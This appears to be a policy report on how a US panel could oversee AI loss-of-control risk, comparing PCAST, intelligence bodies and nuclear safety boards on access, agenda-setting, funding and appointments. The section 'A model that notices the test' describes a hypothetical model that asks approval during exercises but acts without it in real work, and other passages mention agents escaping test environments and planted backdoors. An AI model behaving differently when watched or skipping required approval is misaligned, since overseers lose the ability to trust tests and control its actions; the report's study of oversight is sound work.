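The task force has commissioned outside advice once, when it agreed at its October 15 meeting to request a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members mostly come from outside government. The report is to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area is the closest the task force has come to asking outsiders about loss of control.

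The council does not appear to have published its report by the December 3 meeting.

Trump relaunched the council in January 2025 to promote innovation and "dismantle barriers to scientific progress" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). In March 2026 he named the first 13 of up to 24 members. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, are co-chairs. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of AMD and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Particle.news's *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI*. The computer executives Michael Dell and Safra Catz and the investor Marc Andreessen also joined. None of these eight is known for alignment research.

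Their financial interests are a serious problem for this study. The council will evaluate how well developers control their models, and its members include people who lead or helped found Meta, Google and Nvidia, three of the accord's six signatories. *America's tech titans join White House science council to shape AI strategy* (2026) reports that Andreessen donated to political groups that support Trump, and that Meta, Google and Huang helped pay for the new White House ballroom. Kupor, who will receive the report as a vice chair of the task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm before he joined the government.

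The council's supporters could fairly say that its members know what their companies' systems can do, and that a warning from them would be hard to dismiss as uninformed. The council can also consult specialists. But a reassuring report on model control would do little to persuade anyone who already doubted the companies.

It is also unclear how much secret evidence the council can use. The orders that set up earlier versions of PCAST let its chairs request clearances for members who lacked them, but the White House has not published a list of who is cleared now. Vetting matters because an adviser who learns about American intelligence on foreign AI becomes a more valuable target, and executives with large businesses abroad are especially exposed. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid reports that he had been the target of foreign intelligence efforts, which Nvidia's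 board is investigating, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). His resignation did not automatically end his council membership.

One advantage of PCAST over the task force is that Trump would owe Congress a response to any report PCAST made public, because it is a presidential committee under FACA.

### Pausing, regulating and reporting

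The task force's leaders have said they do not want to slow AI down. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because foreign adversaries would then pose greater dangers. Kupor argued that a slowdown would not stop other countries, and said there was "no magical kill switch". Bessent described AI leaders' warnings about threats to human existence as alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

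They have been less consistent about regulation. According to NDTV, they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. But they told developers they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Two days after the meeting, Clayton said the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat". He was considering mandatory incident reports.

By November, officials had shifted their emphasis from threats to incentives. Shorouk News reports that they urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, so that developers would be more willing to report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they also looked for ways to reassure banks, energy companies and emergency services that disclosed attacks. The administration had not announced compulsory reporting by mid-November, according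 to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

The case for the softer approach is good. Companies had disclosed some of the summer's breakouts weeks or months late, and a few only after outside researchers found them, so officials needed a way to hear sooner. Fuller reports would also help a panel that studied incidents. But if a panel concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep training, it would be advising people who had publicly rejected stopping training before the panel began its work.

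### Permanent seats in the intelligence community

A temporary task force can't watch models improve over several years. If the White House transferred the work or Congress created its own panel, the intelligence community could offer four permanent seats.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would be the simplest option. Clayton could appoint outside experts himself and ask agencies to brief them. But the office is small, and in August 2025 then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced she would cut its staff by more than 40 percent.

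The National Intelligence Council sits inside the same office. It writes National Intelligence Estimates, which combine the agencies' judgments on a major question and record where they disagree. By law its members may include experts from outside government, so alignment researchers could join without a new statute. The law also lets the director remove members at will. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, weeks after an assessment contradicted the administration's claims about the Venezuelan government's control of a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Whatever her reasons, the dismissals could discourage analysts from reporting unwelcome findings about American AI systems.

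The National Security Agency has the most relevant technical staff. It created an AI Security Center in 2023, inside the part of the agency that shares information about cyber threats with companies. Congress later wrote the center into law and gave it duties that include providing guidance on preventing adversaries from manipulating AI systems or extracting secrets from them. That work protects models from attackers but does not address misalignment.

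A panel at the center might be able to examine results that few others could see, from the classified benchmark that the NSA runs under the June executive order. It would also be bound by the secrecy around the government's testing. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's leaders are no safer from dismissal than those at ODNI, since Trump fired the agency's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025.

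The President's Intelligence Advisory Board most resembles the proposed panel in form. President Eisenhower created it in 1956. Its members come from outside government, work without pay and review how well the agencies perform. In 1999 the board published a scathing report on security at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. It recommended a more independent agency to run them, and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) later that year.

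The public can wait decades to read the board's findings. In 1990 its members concluded that American intelligence had underestimated Soviet fears of a surprise attack during a NATO exercise in 1983, but the government did not release their study until 2015. Presidents can also abolish the board, as Jimmy Carter did in 1977. Ronald Reagan restored it four years later.

The four seats do differ on the tests of access, questions, dismissal and publication, but mainly on the first two.

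| Seat | What members could see | Who would choose the questions | Who could dismiss them | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Reports from many agencies, compartment by compartment | The director | The director | What the director released |
| National Intelligence Council | The same reports, plus disagreements among analysts | Policymakers, the director and the council's own officers | The director | Occasional unclassified estimates |
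| NSA's AI Security Center | Signals intelligence and, with permission, tests of new models | The NSA's leaders, within the center's legal duties | The NSA's leaders | Technical guidance, but few test results |
| President's Intelligence Advisory Board | Whatever it needed from the agencies for its reviews | The President and the board | The President | Very little, with rare exceptions |

The advisory board has slightly more freedom than the other options to choose its questions, because its broad duty to review intelligence work lets members look into a failure that no agency has raised. Members could ask whether spy agencies were using a misaligned model or had misjudged a Chinese one, but OpenAI's training methods would fall outside their intelligence mandate unless the President extended it. Under all of the options, some companies might share less because they could not be sure that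 a finding would be kept from agencies that also wanted to use their models for spying.

### The Intelligence Science Board

The intelligence community has had a scientific panel before. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, set up the Intelligence Science Board in 2002 to get independent technical advice, and ODNI took it over after Congress created that office. Its members came largely from universities, industry and former government posts.

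The board's best-known work was *Educing Information*, a public, unclassified study of interrogation from 2006. The government's use of coercive methods was bitterly controversial at the time. The contributors found that the United States had done almost no scientific research on interrogation for decades and that there was little evidence that coercion produced reliable information. In 2009 the Obama administration created an interrogation unit with its own research program, in line with the scientists' advice.

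An alignment panel could follow this example. The researchers chose a subject in which secret practice was ahead of public science, and they wrote most of what they knew without revealing secrets. Much of alignment would suit the same approach. Panel members could read classified accounts of how agencies use AI, identify the general weakness, and publish an analysis of it based on open experiments.

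One well-known report is thin evidence about the board's work, because its other studies mostly stayed out of public view and this one may have been unusually easy to release. No statute protected the board, so ODNI was able to disband it around 2010, after about eight years. ODNI kept other outside committees, so its leaders had not rejected outside advice in general.

### Foreign models and the habit of warning

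Intelligence agencies could give a panel evidence of concealed AI incidents abroad, which Commerce and Energy mostly lack. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, the company or the government might hide it, but intercepted messages or a human source could reveal it. Alignment researchers could then help analysts understand what had happened. Without their advice, an analyst might mistake a control failure for a deliberate attack, and in a crisis a President might retaliate against a government that had not ordered one.

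The agencies are also becoming heavy users of AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum to speed up AI adoption across the military and the intelligence community and to protect advanced models from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A model that sorts intercepts or drafts analysis could mislead its users in ways that no outsider would notice. A panel inside the community could examine the model's errors alongside the secret tasks in which they occurred.

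Analysts also have long experience warning people about events that may never happen. They must state how likely they think an event is, how confident they are and what they assume, and they know that a warning can fail because a reader ignores it. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they find suspicious behavior in a test but can't say whether it would occur in real use. ODNI also has some technical experience through its research agency, IARPA, which ran the TrojAI program to detect hidden behavior that an attacker had planted in a model. Finding a goal that a model acquired by itself is harder, but some of the methods overlap.

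The agencies' record as forecasters is mixed, however. They correctly warned in late 2021 and early 2022 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but in their 2002 estimate they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some analysts dissented on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but the public version of the estimate left out much of the disagreement. A panel on alignment would need to publish its members' dissents, especially while the science is unsettled.

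### Secrecy and the foreign focus

Critics of placing the body in the intelligence community would first object that ODNI's committees are exempt from FACA, the law on open meetings, which would let the director create a panel out of public view. But Clayton could choose not to use the exemption for a panel that did much of its work in the open, and Congress could remove that choice by requiring disclosure in statute.

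The agencies' culture of secrecy is harder to change by statute. Intelligence officers protect sources whose lives may depend on secrecy, and an official who releases too much usually faces more trouble than one who releases too little. That habit would hurt alignment work, where other researchers need details to check a finding and developers need them to fix a fault. The best counterexample is from before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the agencies quickly declassified intelligence about Russian plans so that governments and the public could prepare. But they did so because the President wanted the information released. A president might be less willing to release evidence that an American company had lost control of its best model.

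A deeper difficulty is that the intelligence community exists mainly to understand foreign threats, while the most detailed evidence of loss of control in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute's tests of American models. The law also limits what the agencies may do at home. The CIA, for instance, has no police or subpoena powers and no internal security role, a restriction Congress wrote in 1947 to prevent the growth of a secret police. Americans would have good reason to object if spy agencies began collecting the internal records of domestic companies, even to make AI safer.

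Clayton's dealings with Anthropic partly answer this objection, since they show that an intelligence chief can talk to American developers without spying on them. But he did this as head of a White House task force, and a successor at ODNI might not have the same role. The NSA can also test models that companies volunteer, but a panel that relied on companies to volunteer their models would still be least effective in the areas with the strongest recent evidence.

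The intelligence agencies would therefore be better suited to a supporting role. A panel based elsewhere could have a few members cleared to read intelligence on foreign AI, and the National Intelligence Council could consult them when writing estimates on the subject. The agencies would decide which compartments to open, as they would for any outside group, but they would not control the panel's work on American models.

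## Who sets the agenda, and whether the body could raise questions nobody asked

At most of the places that could house an alignment panel, an official who uses or promotes AI would also choose the panel's questions. The obvious remedy is self-tasking, the authority to open a study without a request. Two nuclear safety bodies have had versions of this authority. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on civilian reactors, is losing it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, has had to fight for the access that makes the authority useful.

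### Five ways to choose the questions

The simplest way to set the agenda is for a sponsor to order a study, as the Super Intelligence Force did when it asked the President's science council about model control. An official who requests advice is more likely to read it and will usually give the body access to the files it needs. But the official can also leave a subject out, or word the question so narrowly that an honest answer cannot hurt the program.

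A sponsor and a panel can instead negotiate a list of study topics, as JASON and the federally funded research centers do with the agencies that pay them. Members know which technical problems are ready to be studied, and the sponsor knows which decisions are coming up. But the sponsor has more bargaining power, because a panel with one source of money can rarely walk away. Members may also drop a contentious topic before the talks begin, and nobody outside would find out.

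Congress can write topics into law, which stops an agency from canceling them. The reactor committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant, whether or not the NRC wants its opinion. But required work can leave little time for other questions. According to NRC's *Strengthen the Role of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the agency's reform plan after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident called for a law to end the committee's "compulsory jurisdiction", and the committee agreed that its role needed strengthening. The law still requires the reviews. A list of topics also goes out of date. If Congress had written one for AI in 2021, it would probably have left out agents that escape their test environments.

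If members can start their own studies, they can raise questions that no program manager would ask. But they may also pursue pet subjects, and the agency has less reason to help with work it did not request.

Finally, outsiders can petition the panel. An engineer at an AI company or a researcher abroad may notice a fault long before the panel does. The reactor committee takes public comments, which is much weaker than a right to petition. At a July 2026 meeting on a large package of rule changes, it allowed an hour and a half for comments and asked speakers to keep to three minutes each, according to the transcript, NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). The chair said the remarks would inform the committee's deliberations but would not enter the rulemaking record, and nobody was required to reply to the speakers. A stronger rule would make the panel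 decide within, say, 60 days whether to take up a petition, and give its reasons. Organized campaigns would then use some of the panel's time, and outsiders still could not petition about a secret system they had never heard of.

### What the statutes and charters allow

The exact wording matters because a body can appear to have self-tasking authority when an agency has only lent it.

| Body | Words on choosing questions | Where they appear | What the recipient owes |
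|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguards committee | "such other duties as the Commission may request" | Statute | No reply |
| Reactor Safeguards committee | "on its own initiative, may conduct reviews" | NRC regulation and committee charter | No reply, except to proposals for new rules |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | "shall investigate any event or practice" that it determines may harm public health and safety | Statute | Public acceptance or rejection of formal recommendations |
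| Most federal inspectors general | Investigations that are "in the judgment of the Inspector General, necessary or desirable" | Statute | No fixed reply, but regular reports tell Congress about unfinished recommendations |

The reactor committee's statute, *42 USC 2039*, lets the NRC appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms. It requires them to review the studies and applications referred to them, advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards, and perform any other duties the NRC requests. The committee's freedom to start its own reviews comes from a sentence in the NRC's regulations, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, which covers "specific generic matters or nuclear facility safety-related items". The committee's NRC charter quotes the same sentence, but this adds no protection because the NRC can change both the regulation and the charter.

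The Board's mandate is firmer because Congress wrote it into the U.S. Code and used "shall" where the NRC used "may". If members decide that a practice at a weapons site may endanger the public, they have to investigate, and the energy secretary cannot object that nobody requested it. Members still have plenty of discretion because they decide whether the danger exists.

An equivalent clause for AI could require a panel to investigate any behavior by a government-used model that panel members determine "may indicate" misalignment or loss of control. The clause would need to define "may indicate," because almost any odd output could meet that standard and the panel could not investigate every case.

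### How the reactor committee gained and lost its freedom

The committee's most important question was whether a containment building could hold a melted core, which no single application had required it to consider. In the mid-1960s, members reviewing plans for the much larger reactors utilities were ordering realized that the building might fail, a scenario later called the "China syndrome". They pressed the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, which in 1966 set up a task force under William Ergen, a former committee member. In its report the next year, the task force judged a core melt unlikely and emergency cooling reliable, but conceded that a melted core could breach the containment if the cooling failed. Emergency cooling became the central dispute in reactor safety, and the commission adopted stricter requirements for it in 1973 after long public hearings.

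Funding was a bigger obstacle for the committee than access to information. Companies needed the committee's review to get a license, so they had a strong reason to answer its questions. But the committee could only recommend research on core melting, and the commission decided whether to pay for it.

In 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave members of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a part in writing safety regulations. Members could propose that the NRC start work on a new rule. *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* required the agency to answer in writing within 90 days and to give reasons if it declined or deferred the proposal. The NRC posted both the proposal and its answer on its website.

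President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 reversed this. It directed the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the statutory minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues, according to an NRC web page. The own-initiative sentence was still in the regulations in October 2025. Yet the chair, Gregory Halnon, said as he opened the July 2026 meeting that members would consider other safety matters "at the direction of the Commission". The rule changes before them that day had 17 provisions, and in the letter that followed, the ACRS members limited themselves to the novel aspects of five topics.

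The NRC then wrote the narrower role into its regulations. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November 17 rule that limits the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally required. The rule ends the committee's regular assessments of NRC safety research and its right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC can still request a particular study. The rule was to take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC received significant adverse comments by December 17.

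The committee lost its freedom to choose questions even though its statute did not change, and apparently there was no public dispute. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that Halnon endorsed the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission. He may well believe that, but the NRC appoints the members, so his support is weak evidence that they were content.

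Supporters of the change reasonably complain about repetition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had urged the committee to merge duplicate meetings and the NRC to steer it toward novel, safety-significant issues. A bill now before the Senate would write a similar limit into law. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill passed the House in November. In remarks published in the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*, Representative Diana Harshbarger said the committee would concentrate on novel issues that it had not "previously acted upon".

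That limit would work badly for AI because models change more than equipment such as pumps. A developer can retrain a model in weeks, and a fault the panel has already studied may return in a form that is harder to detect. An official could use the rule against repeated subjects to refuse a second study of hidden goals, even if the first examined a model that nobody uses any more.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

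Congress created the Board in 1988, after years of safety failures at the plants that made nuclear weapons. Its formal recommendations start an exchange that the energy secretary cannot ignore. The procedure is in U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

1. The Board gives the secretary a draft at least 30 days before it sends the final version.
2. The Board publishes the recommendation and invites public comment.
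3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the Board agrees, to accept or reject it in whole or in part.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the Board can reaffirm or revise its advice, and the secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons.
5. If the secretary accepts, the department must write a plan for carrying it out.

The secretary still makes the decision but has to make it publicly. To reject a warning, the secretary must sign a document that Congress and the press can quote if an accident follows. This considerably discourages rejection, but it also tempts a secretary to accept a recommendation and then carry it out slowly.

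One of the Board's best-known inquiries began with a letter from Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer on a plant for treating radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington state. In July 2010 he told the Board that managers had removed him from the project after he raised safety concerns. Nobody at the department had asked for an inquiry. The Board's investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and collected more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 the Board concluded that the project's safety culture was flawed and recommended that the secretary take direct responsibility for fixing it. The department disputed some of the findings but accepted the recommendation, then examined safety culture at its other nuclear sites. An outsider's petition was effective here because the Board could compel testimony and the secretary had to respond to its recommendation.

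A more recent warning from the Board has had less effect. Scientists at an underground laboratory in Nevada combine nuclear material with explosives in experiments designed to stop short of a chain reaction. In 2024 the Board wrote to the energy secretary that faults run through the site, that officials had known of them since at least 1989, and that nobody had established whether they could still move. One of the Board's engineers explained in Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) that an earthquake might topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off. The department replied in December 2024 that it was planning to investigate, but at a scientific meeting in April 2026 the Board's staff said the department had taken no substantive action. A letter does not trigger the formal duty to accept or reject, and the Board had no way to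 make anyone study the faults.

The Board's worst dispute over access began in May 2018, when the department issued an order that let officials treat lower-hazard facilities as outside the Board's reach and withhold documents that were still in draft. Congress responded the next year by replacing the Board's right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access" and specifying that a facility's hazard category made no difference. The dispute shows how much a body's access can depend on the exact wording of its statute. It also shows that the Board still needed Congress to protect its access, despite having subpoena power and three decades of experience.

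Private contractors operate the weapons sites, and the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires them to cooperate only "to the extent provided" in their contracts, or if they consent. The department can put cooperation into every contract because it owns the sites. This remaining gap would be a bigger problem for an AI panel, because AI developers own their models and have many other customers.

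DNFSB (2016), a compilation of the Board's founding law, sets a quorum of three of its five members, although fewer can hold hearings. Under that rule, a President who disliked the Board's questions could have stopped its formal recommendations by leaving three seats empty.

### An inspector general's wider question

Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies they belong to. The law generally bars agency heads from stopping an inquiry or preventing one from starting, with exceptions for secret work. For example, the defense secretary can halt an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence. Congress must then get notice within 30 days, and the secretary must explain the decision.

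In January 2003 a senior CIA official asked the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, to look into reports that interrogators had used unauthorized methods on one prisoner. Helgerson had also heard that other employees were uneasy, so he opened a review of the entire detention and interrogation program. His May 2004 report found that some interrogators had gone beyond their instructions and that waterboarding had differed from what Justice Department lawyers had approved. Soon afterward the CIA's director suspended the harshest techniques while lawyers reconsidered them, though the agency later resumed some. The public could not read most of the report until 2009. In 2007 a later director ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's own office, which some members of Congress saw as an attempt to intimidate him.

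Other inspectors general have had trouble getting records. Starting in 2010, the FBI withheld wiretap, grand jury and credit information from the Justice Department's inspector general. The department's lawyers partly sided with the FBI in 2015, and Congress settled the dispute in 2016 with a law giving inspectors general access to all agency records.

An alignment panel without this power could take its concerns to an inspector general, who could open an inquiry. Few auditors could tell a misaligned model from a badly configured one, so the inspector general could recruit cleared panel members as technical advisers. This arrangement would cover only models that the agency used, and the panel would have to persuade the inspector general to act.

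### What a right to ask needs behind it

Self-tasking authority lets members vote to start a study, but it does not oblige anyone to talk to them. To study alignment, members need access to people as well as records, because the engineers who run a model often know which logs are misleading and which safeguards were off. Members also need access to the model itself. A transcript shows what the model did once, but an evaluator who can rerun the model with one condition changed has a chance of finding out why.

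Those experiments cost money. A sponsor that approves each expense can let a panel choose any question and then refuse to pay for computing time. A reserved budget avoids this if it covers staff and secure computers as well as travel. Unless someone is required to reply to the finished report, officials can file it without acting on it, as the ordinary rules for advisory committees allow. The Board's Nevada warning suggests that the reply should have to include a date for the next step, because otherwise a promise to make plans could meet the requirement.

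For a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a clause letting members start their own studies would also have to state that the federal officer who approves the agenda cannot block a study they have properly opened.

### A model that notices the test

Suppose the Defense Department asks a panel of 12 cleared experts whether a model helps staff defend military networks. In 300 simulated attacks, the model finds intruders faster than people do, so the answer seems to be yes.

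But one member reading the logs notices that the model asks for approval before it cuts a computer off from the network in simulations, yet often goes ahead without asking in a small sample of real work. In several simulations, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like an exercise. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a standing approval that operators give during real work. To find out, the panel would run the same 100 tasks twice, once with clues that they are an exercise and once without. If the model asked for approval in 95 of the first set and 60 of the second, the gap would probably not be due to chance. The panel would still not know why the model behaved differently, but the department would know that its usual tests overstated how cautious the model was.

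If the sponsor alone sets the questions, the panel can still report what it saw. A model that changes its behavior during tests casts doubt on the tests, and therefore on the answer the sponsor wanted. Members could say so in the first paragraph of their report and ask for permission to run the matched tasks. But they could not insist on running them, or check whether the same model behaved this way in an intelligence agency. A sponsor in a hurry might accept a favorable answer and postpone dealing with the warning.

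With a negotiated agenda, the panel could propose the experiment at its next meeting with the sponsor to set the list of studies. It might give up a study it cared less about in exchange, or accept a version limited to network defense. If the list was set once a year, the model could be in use for months before the talks, and its developer might have replaced it by the time the study began.

If Congress sets the topics, a clause on "whether models behave differently when tested" would let the body examine that question at once. If the statute mentioned only cyber performance, members would have to persuade a congressional committee to add the topic, probably in the next defense authorization act. They could not describe secret logs to just any staff member, so the law would need to name the committees and cleared staff they could approach.

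A self-tasking panel could vote that week to request the model, the instructions it is given in real work, and interviews with its operators. This is the fastest of the five arrangements if the department cooperates, but the vote achieves little if it does not. The panel would need a legal right to the logs, money for the 200 runs, and a contract requiring the developer to supply the same version of the model. In its report, the panel should recommend something the department could accept or reject, such as a rule that the model may not isolate computers without approval until the cause is clear.

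A petition would help most when someone outside the panel had already noticed a problem. An operator who had seen the model act without permission could send the panel a confidential report, and the panel would have to say whether it would investigate. An outside researcher might petition about the same behavior in a public version of the model without knowing that the department used the model. The panel could connect the two reports, which neither petitioner could do. But if nobody wrote in, worried members would have no petition to act on.

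### Do sponsors really avoid awkward questions?

Officials sometimes seek outside scrutiny of their own programs, so the case for self-tasking is too strong when it claims that they will not order studies that threaten those programs. The National Nuclear Security Administration let JASON check its estimates of how long warheads would last, and the CIA official who contacted Helgerson was reporting on his own part of the agency. Officials may want an outside opinion because they are worried, or because Congress will not believe them without one.

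A weaker claim, that sponsors are more likely to ask whether a program has a fault they can fix than whether they should have the program at all, is much easier to defend. The same CIA official asked about one prisoner and did not ask for a review of the program. The department that had to answer the Board's questions tried to limit what the Board could see. Nobody can measure how often sponsors avoid the larger question, because a study that no one orders leaves no report. But an alignment panel's findings might require an agency to give up a useful system, so the agency would have a strong incentive to ask a narrower question.

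Critics of self-tasking warn of mission drift. The NRC now excludes physical security and emergency planning outside a plant from the committee's reviews because it considers them tangential to a facility's safety. An alignment panel would also need some boundary, since work on copyright or jobs would waste its members' rare expertise. But whoever draws the boundary can also use it to exclude inconvenient subjects. For example, the theft of a model's weights could be excluded as a security matter, even though a thief could remove the safeguards that kept the model under control. A statute could limit the panel to subjects plausibly connected to loss of control or pursuit of unintended goals, and let members decide which subjects qualify.

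Losing sponsors' trust is a more serious drawback. An agency that expects every briefing to start an investigation will give shorter briefings, and a developer that shares models voluntarily can stop. The 2018 order supports this worry, since it came from the department the Board had been criticizing. Yet the Board kept working with that department, and the UK AI Security Institute still received a new OpenAI model after two unflattering reports on earlier ones. Surprising sponsors probably does more damage than criticizing them, and the Board reduces surprise by sending a draft 30 days ahead. The sponsor can then correct mistakes and prepare its answer, but it can't change the conclusion.

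Speculative alarms would also be a risk, particularly in a field where experts disagree about basic questions. People would soon stop listening to a panel that announced a catastrophe every year. The Nevada letter is a good model of restraint. The Board pointed out that nobody had checked whether the faults might move, described what could happen if they did, and asked for the missing evidence, without claiming that they were about to move. In the network example, a panel could likewise report the gap between tests and real work without claiming that the model was scheming.

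Duplication is the easiest objection to answer with numbers, at least for the reactor committee. The NRC estimated that its rule would save $16.1 million in total, but only about $350,000 to $390,000 a year after discounting, according to American Nuclear Society figures cited by The Vanguard USA. The agency's annual spending is close to $1 billion. Delays may cost companies more than these figures show, but an alignment panel would not be reviewing licenses, so it could not delay them. The panel should still read the tests by CAISI and the British institute before running its own, though a second test by people with no stake in the first would sometimes be worth paying for.

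### Partial self-tasking

A right to choose every question would be hard to pass and might leave officials without the advice they need. A more realistic compromise is to reserve a share of the members' time for questions they choose themselves. If each of the 12 members worked 30 days a year, the panel would have 360 working days. Reserving a fifth would give members 72 days, enough for one careful study or several short ones, and leave the sponsor 288. The reserve should not shrink when the sponsor is busy, since members are most likely to see something new then. Unused days could carry over for a year so that members would not invent a study to use them up.

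A vote can filter out members' personal causes, but requiring a simple majority may also block worthwhile questions. The member who notices a strange log entry might be the only one on the panel who works on deception in language models. Two thresholds would work better. Any three members could open a preliminary inquiry of ten working days, with access to existing logs and a small computing budget. Seven would have to agree before the panel requested new experiments or interviews outside the sponsor's agency. The sponsor could comment at each stage but not vote.

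Some official will also want the power to stop a study that could expose a source or interfere with an operation. Those risks are sometimes real, and Congress would probably reject a proposal that allowed no such power. The defense secretary's power over inspectors general is a workable precedent because its use must be explained by a deadline. For the alignment panel, the official should have to sign the order personally, limit it to the sensitive part of the study and send the reasons to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees within 30 days. Members should be able to send those committees a reply, classified if necessary, and to ask again to do the study after six months, since the model may still be in use after the operation has ended.

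## Funding, appointments and reporting lines

Even if a panel can choose its own questions, officials who dislike a report can cut its funding, replace its members, revoke their clearances, end its contract or stop sending it files. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 greatly weakened the best-known protection, a law against dismissing members without cause.

### Who pays

A single sponsor can stop a study before it is finished, as the Interior Department did in August 2017 when it told the National Academies to halt a $1 million study of whether surface coal mining harmed the health of people living nearby. The department said it was reviewing its larger grants, and the committee never finished its work. The Academies choose their own committee members, and an agency may not use their advice if it managed or controlled the committee. These rules protect what a committee writes but don't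 prevent a sponsor from ending its funding.

A body with several sponsors is harder for any one of them to shut down. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that studies air pollution, has long taken about half its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers, so neither side can easily claim that the other bought the results. An AI panel could split its costs between the government and developers in the same way. Developers would preferably contribute through a compulsory levy, so that a company could not stop paying after an unfavorable report. But the government and developers might share an interest in avoiding some subjects, such as a military contract between them.

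If the panel had its own line in the federal budget, Congress would decide its funding instead of the agency it advises. Congress could still end that funding, as it did in 1995 with its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost about $20 million a year. The executive branch can also withhold money that Congress has approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold $4 billion in approved foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Multi-year funding would help a panel survive a short dispute. It would also help if the panel could send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the President, as the National Transportation Safety Board can.

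An endowment offers the most freedom, but a $10 million annual budget would require $250 million in capital if trustees spent 4 percent a year. The money is also safe only while the trustees keep control of it. In March 2025 the administration removed most of the board of the US Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation that Congress had founded, and took over its headquarters and assets. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful, but an appeals court suspended her ruling.

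The costs below are approximate.

| Source of money | Example | Yearly cost | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main sponsor | JASON | $3 million in overhead, plus the studies | The sponsor |
| Several sponsors | Health Effects Institute | Around $10 million | Either main sponsor could remove about half |
| Separate budget line | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | $4 million | Congress |
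| Separate budget line | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Over $10 million | Congress |
| Separate budget line | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Over $40 million | Congress |

An alignment panel would probably fall in the middle of this range. Twelve part-time members might cost $400,000 a year and 15 staff about $4 million, with several million more for secure offices and computing. At that price a separate budget line is the most practical choice, since Congress is unlikely to set aside $250 million for an untested body.

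### Choosing members

Staggered terms slow a President's takeover of an advisory body, but one President can still appoint most of its members in a single term. If 12 members served six years each and two terms ended every year, a President who made all the appointments would fill eight seats in four years without dismissing anyone. A fixed term also sets only a maximum length of service. Since the nineteenth century, courts have let Presidents remove officials before their terms ended.

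Dividing appointments among several people can prevent a President from filling an advisory body with allies. On the US-China commission, for example, four party leaders in Congress each choose three of the 12 members. Party leaders may still prefer loyal supporters to experts. Congress reduced that risk for the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises it on health spending, by having the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) appoint all 17 members. An alignment panel could use either method, with the National Academies supplying a list of qualified candidates.

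### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Until recently, drafters who wanted to protect members from dismissal barred the President from removing them except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The statute for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has no such clause, which leaves its members less protected from removal.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. Its members study secret programs and explain them to the public, much as an alignment panel would. The President appoints the five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) credits the board with a clear account of the government's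 bulk collection of phone records, a program Congress ended in 2015. In 2023 the members split over another surveillance power, and the two Republicans issued their own analysis.

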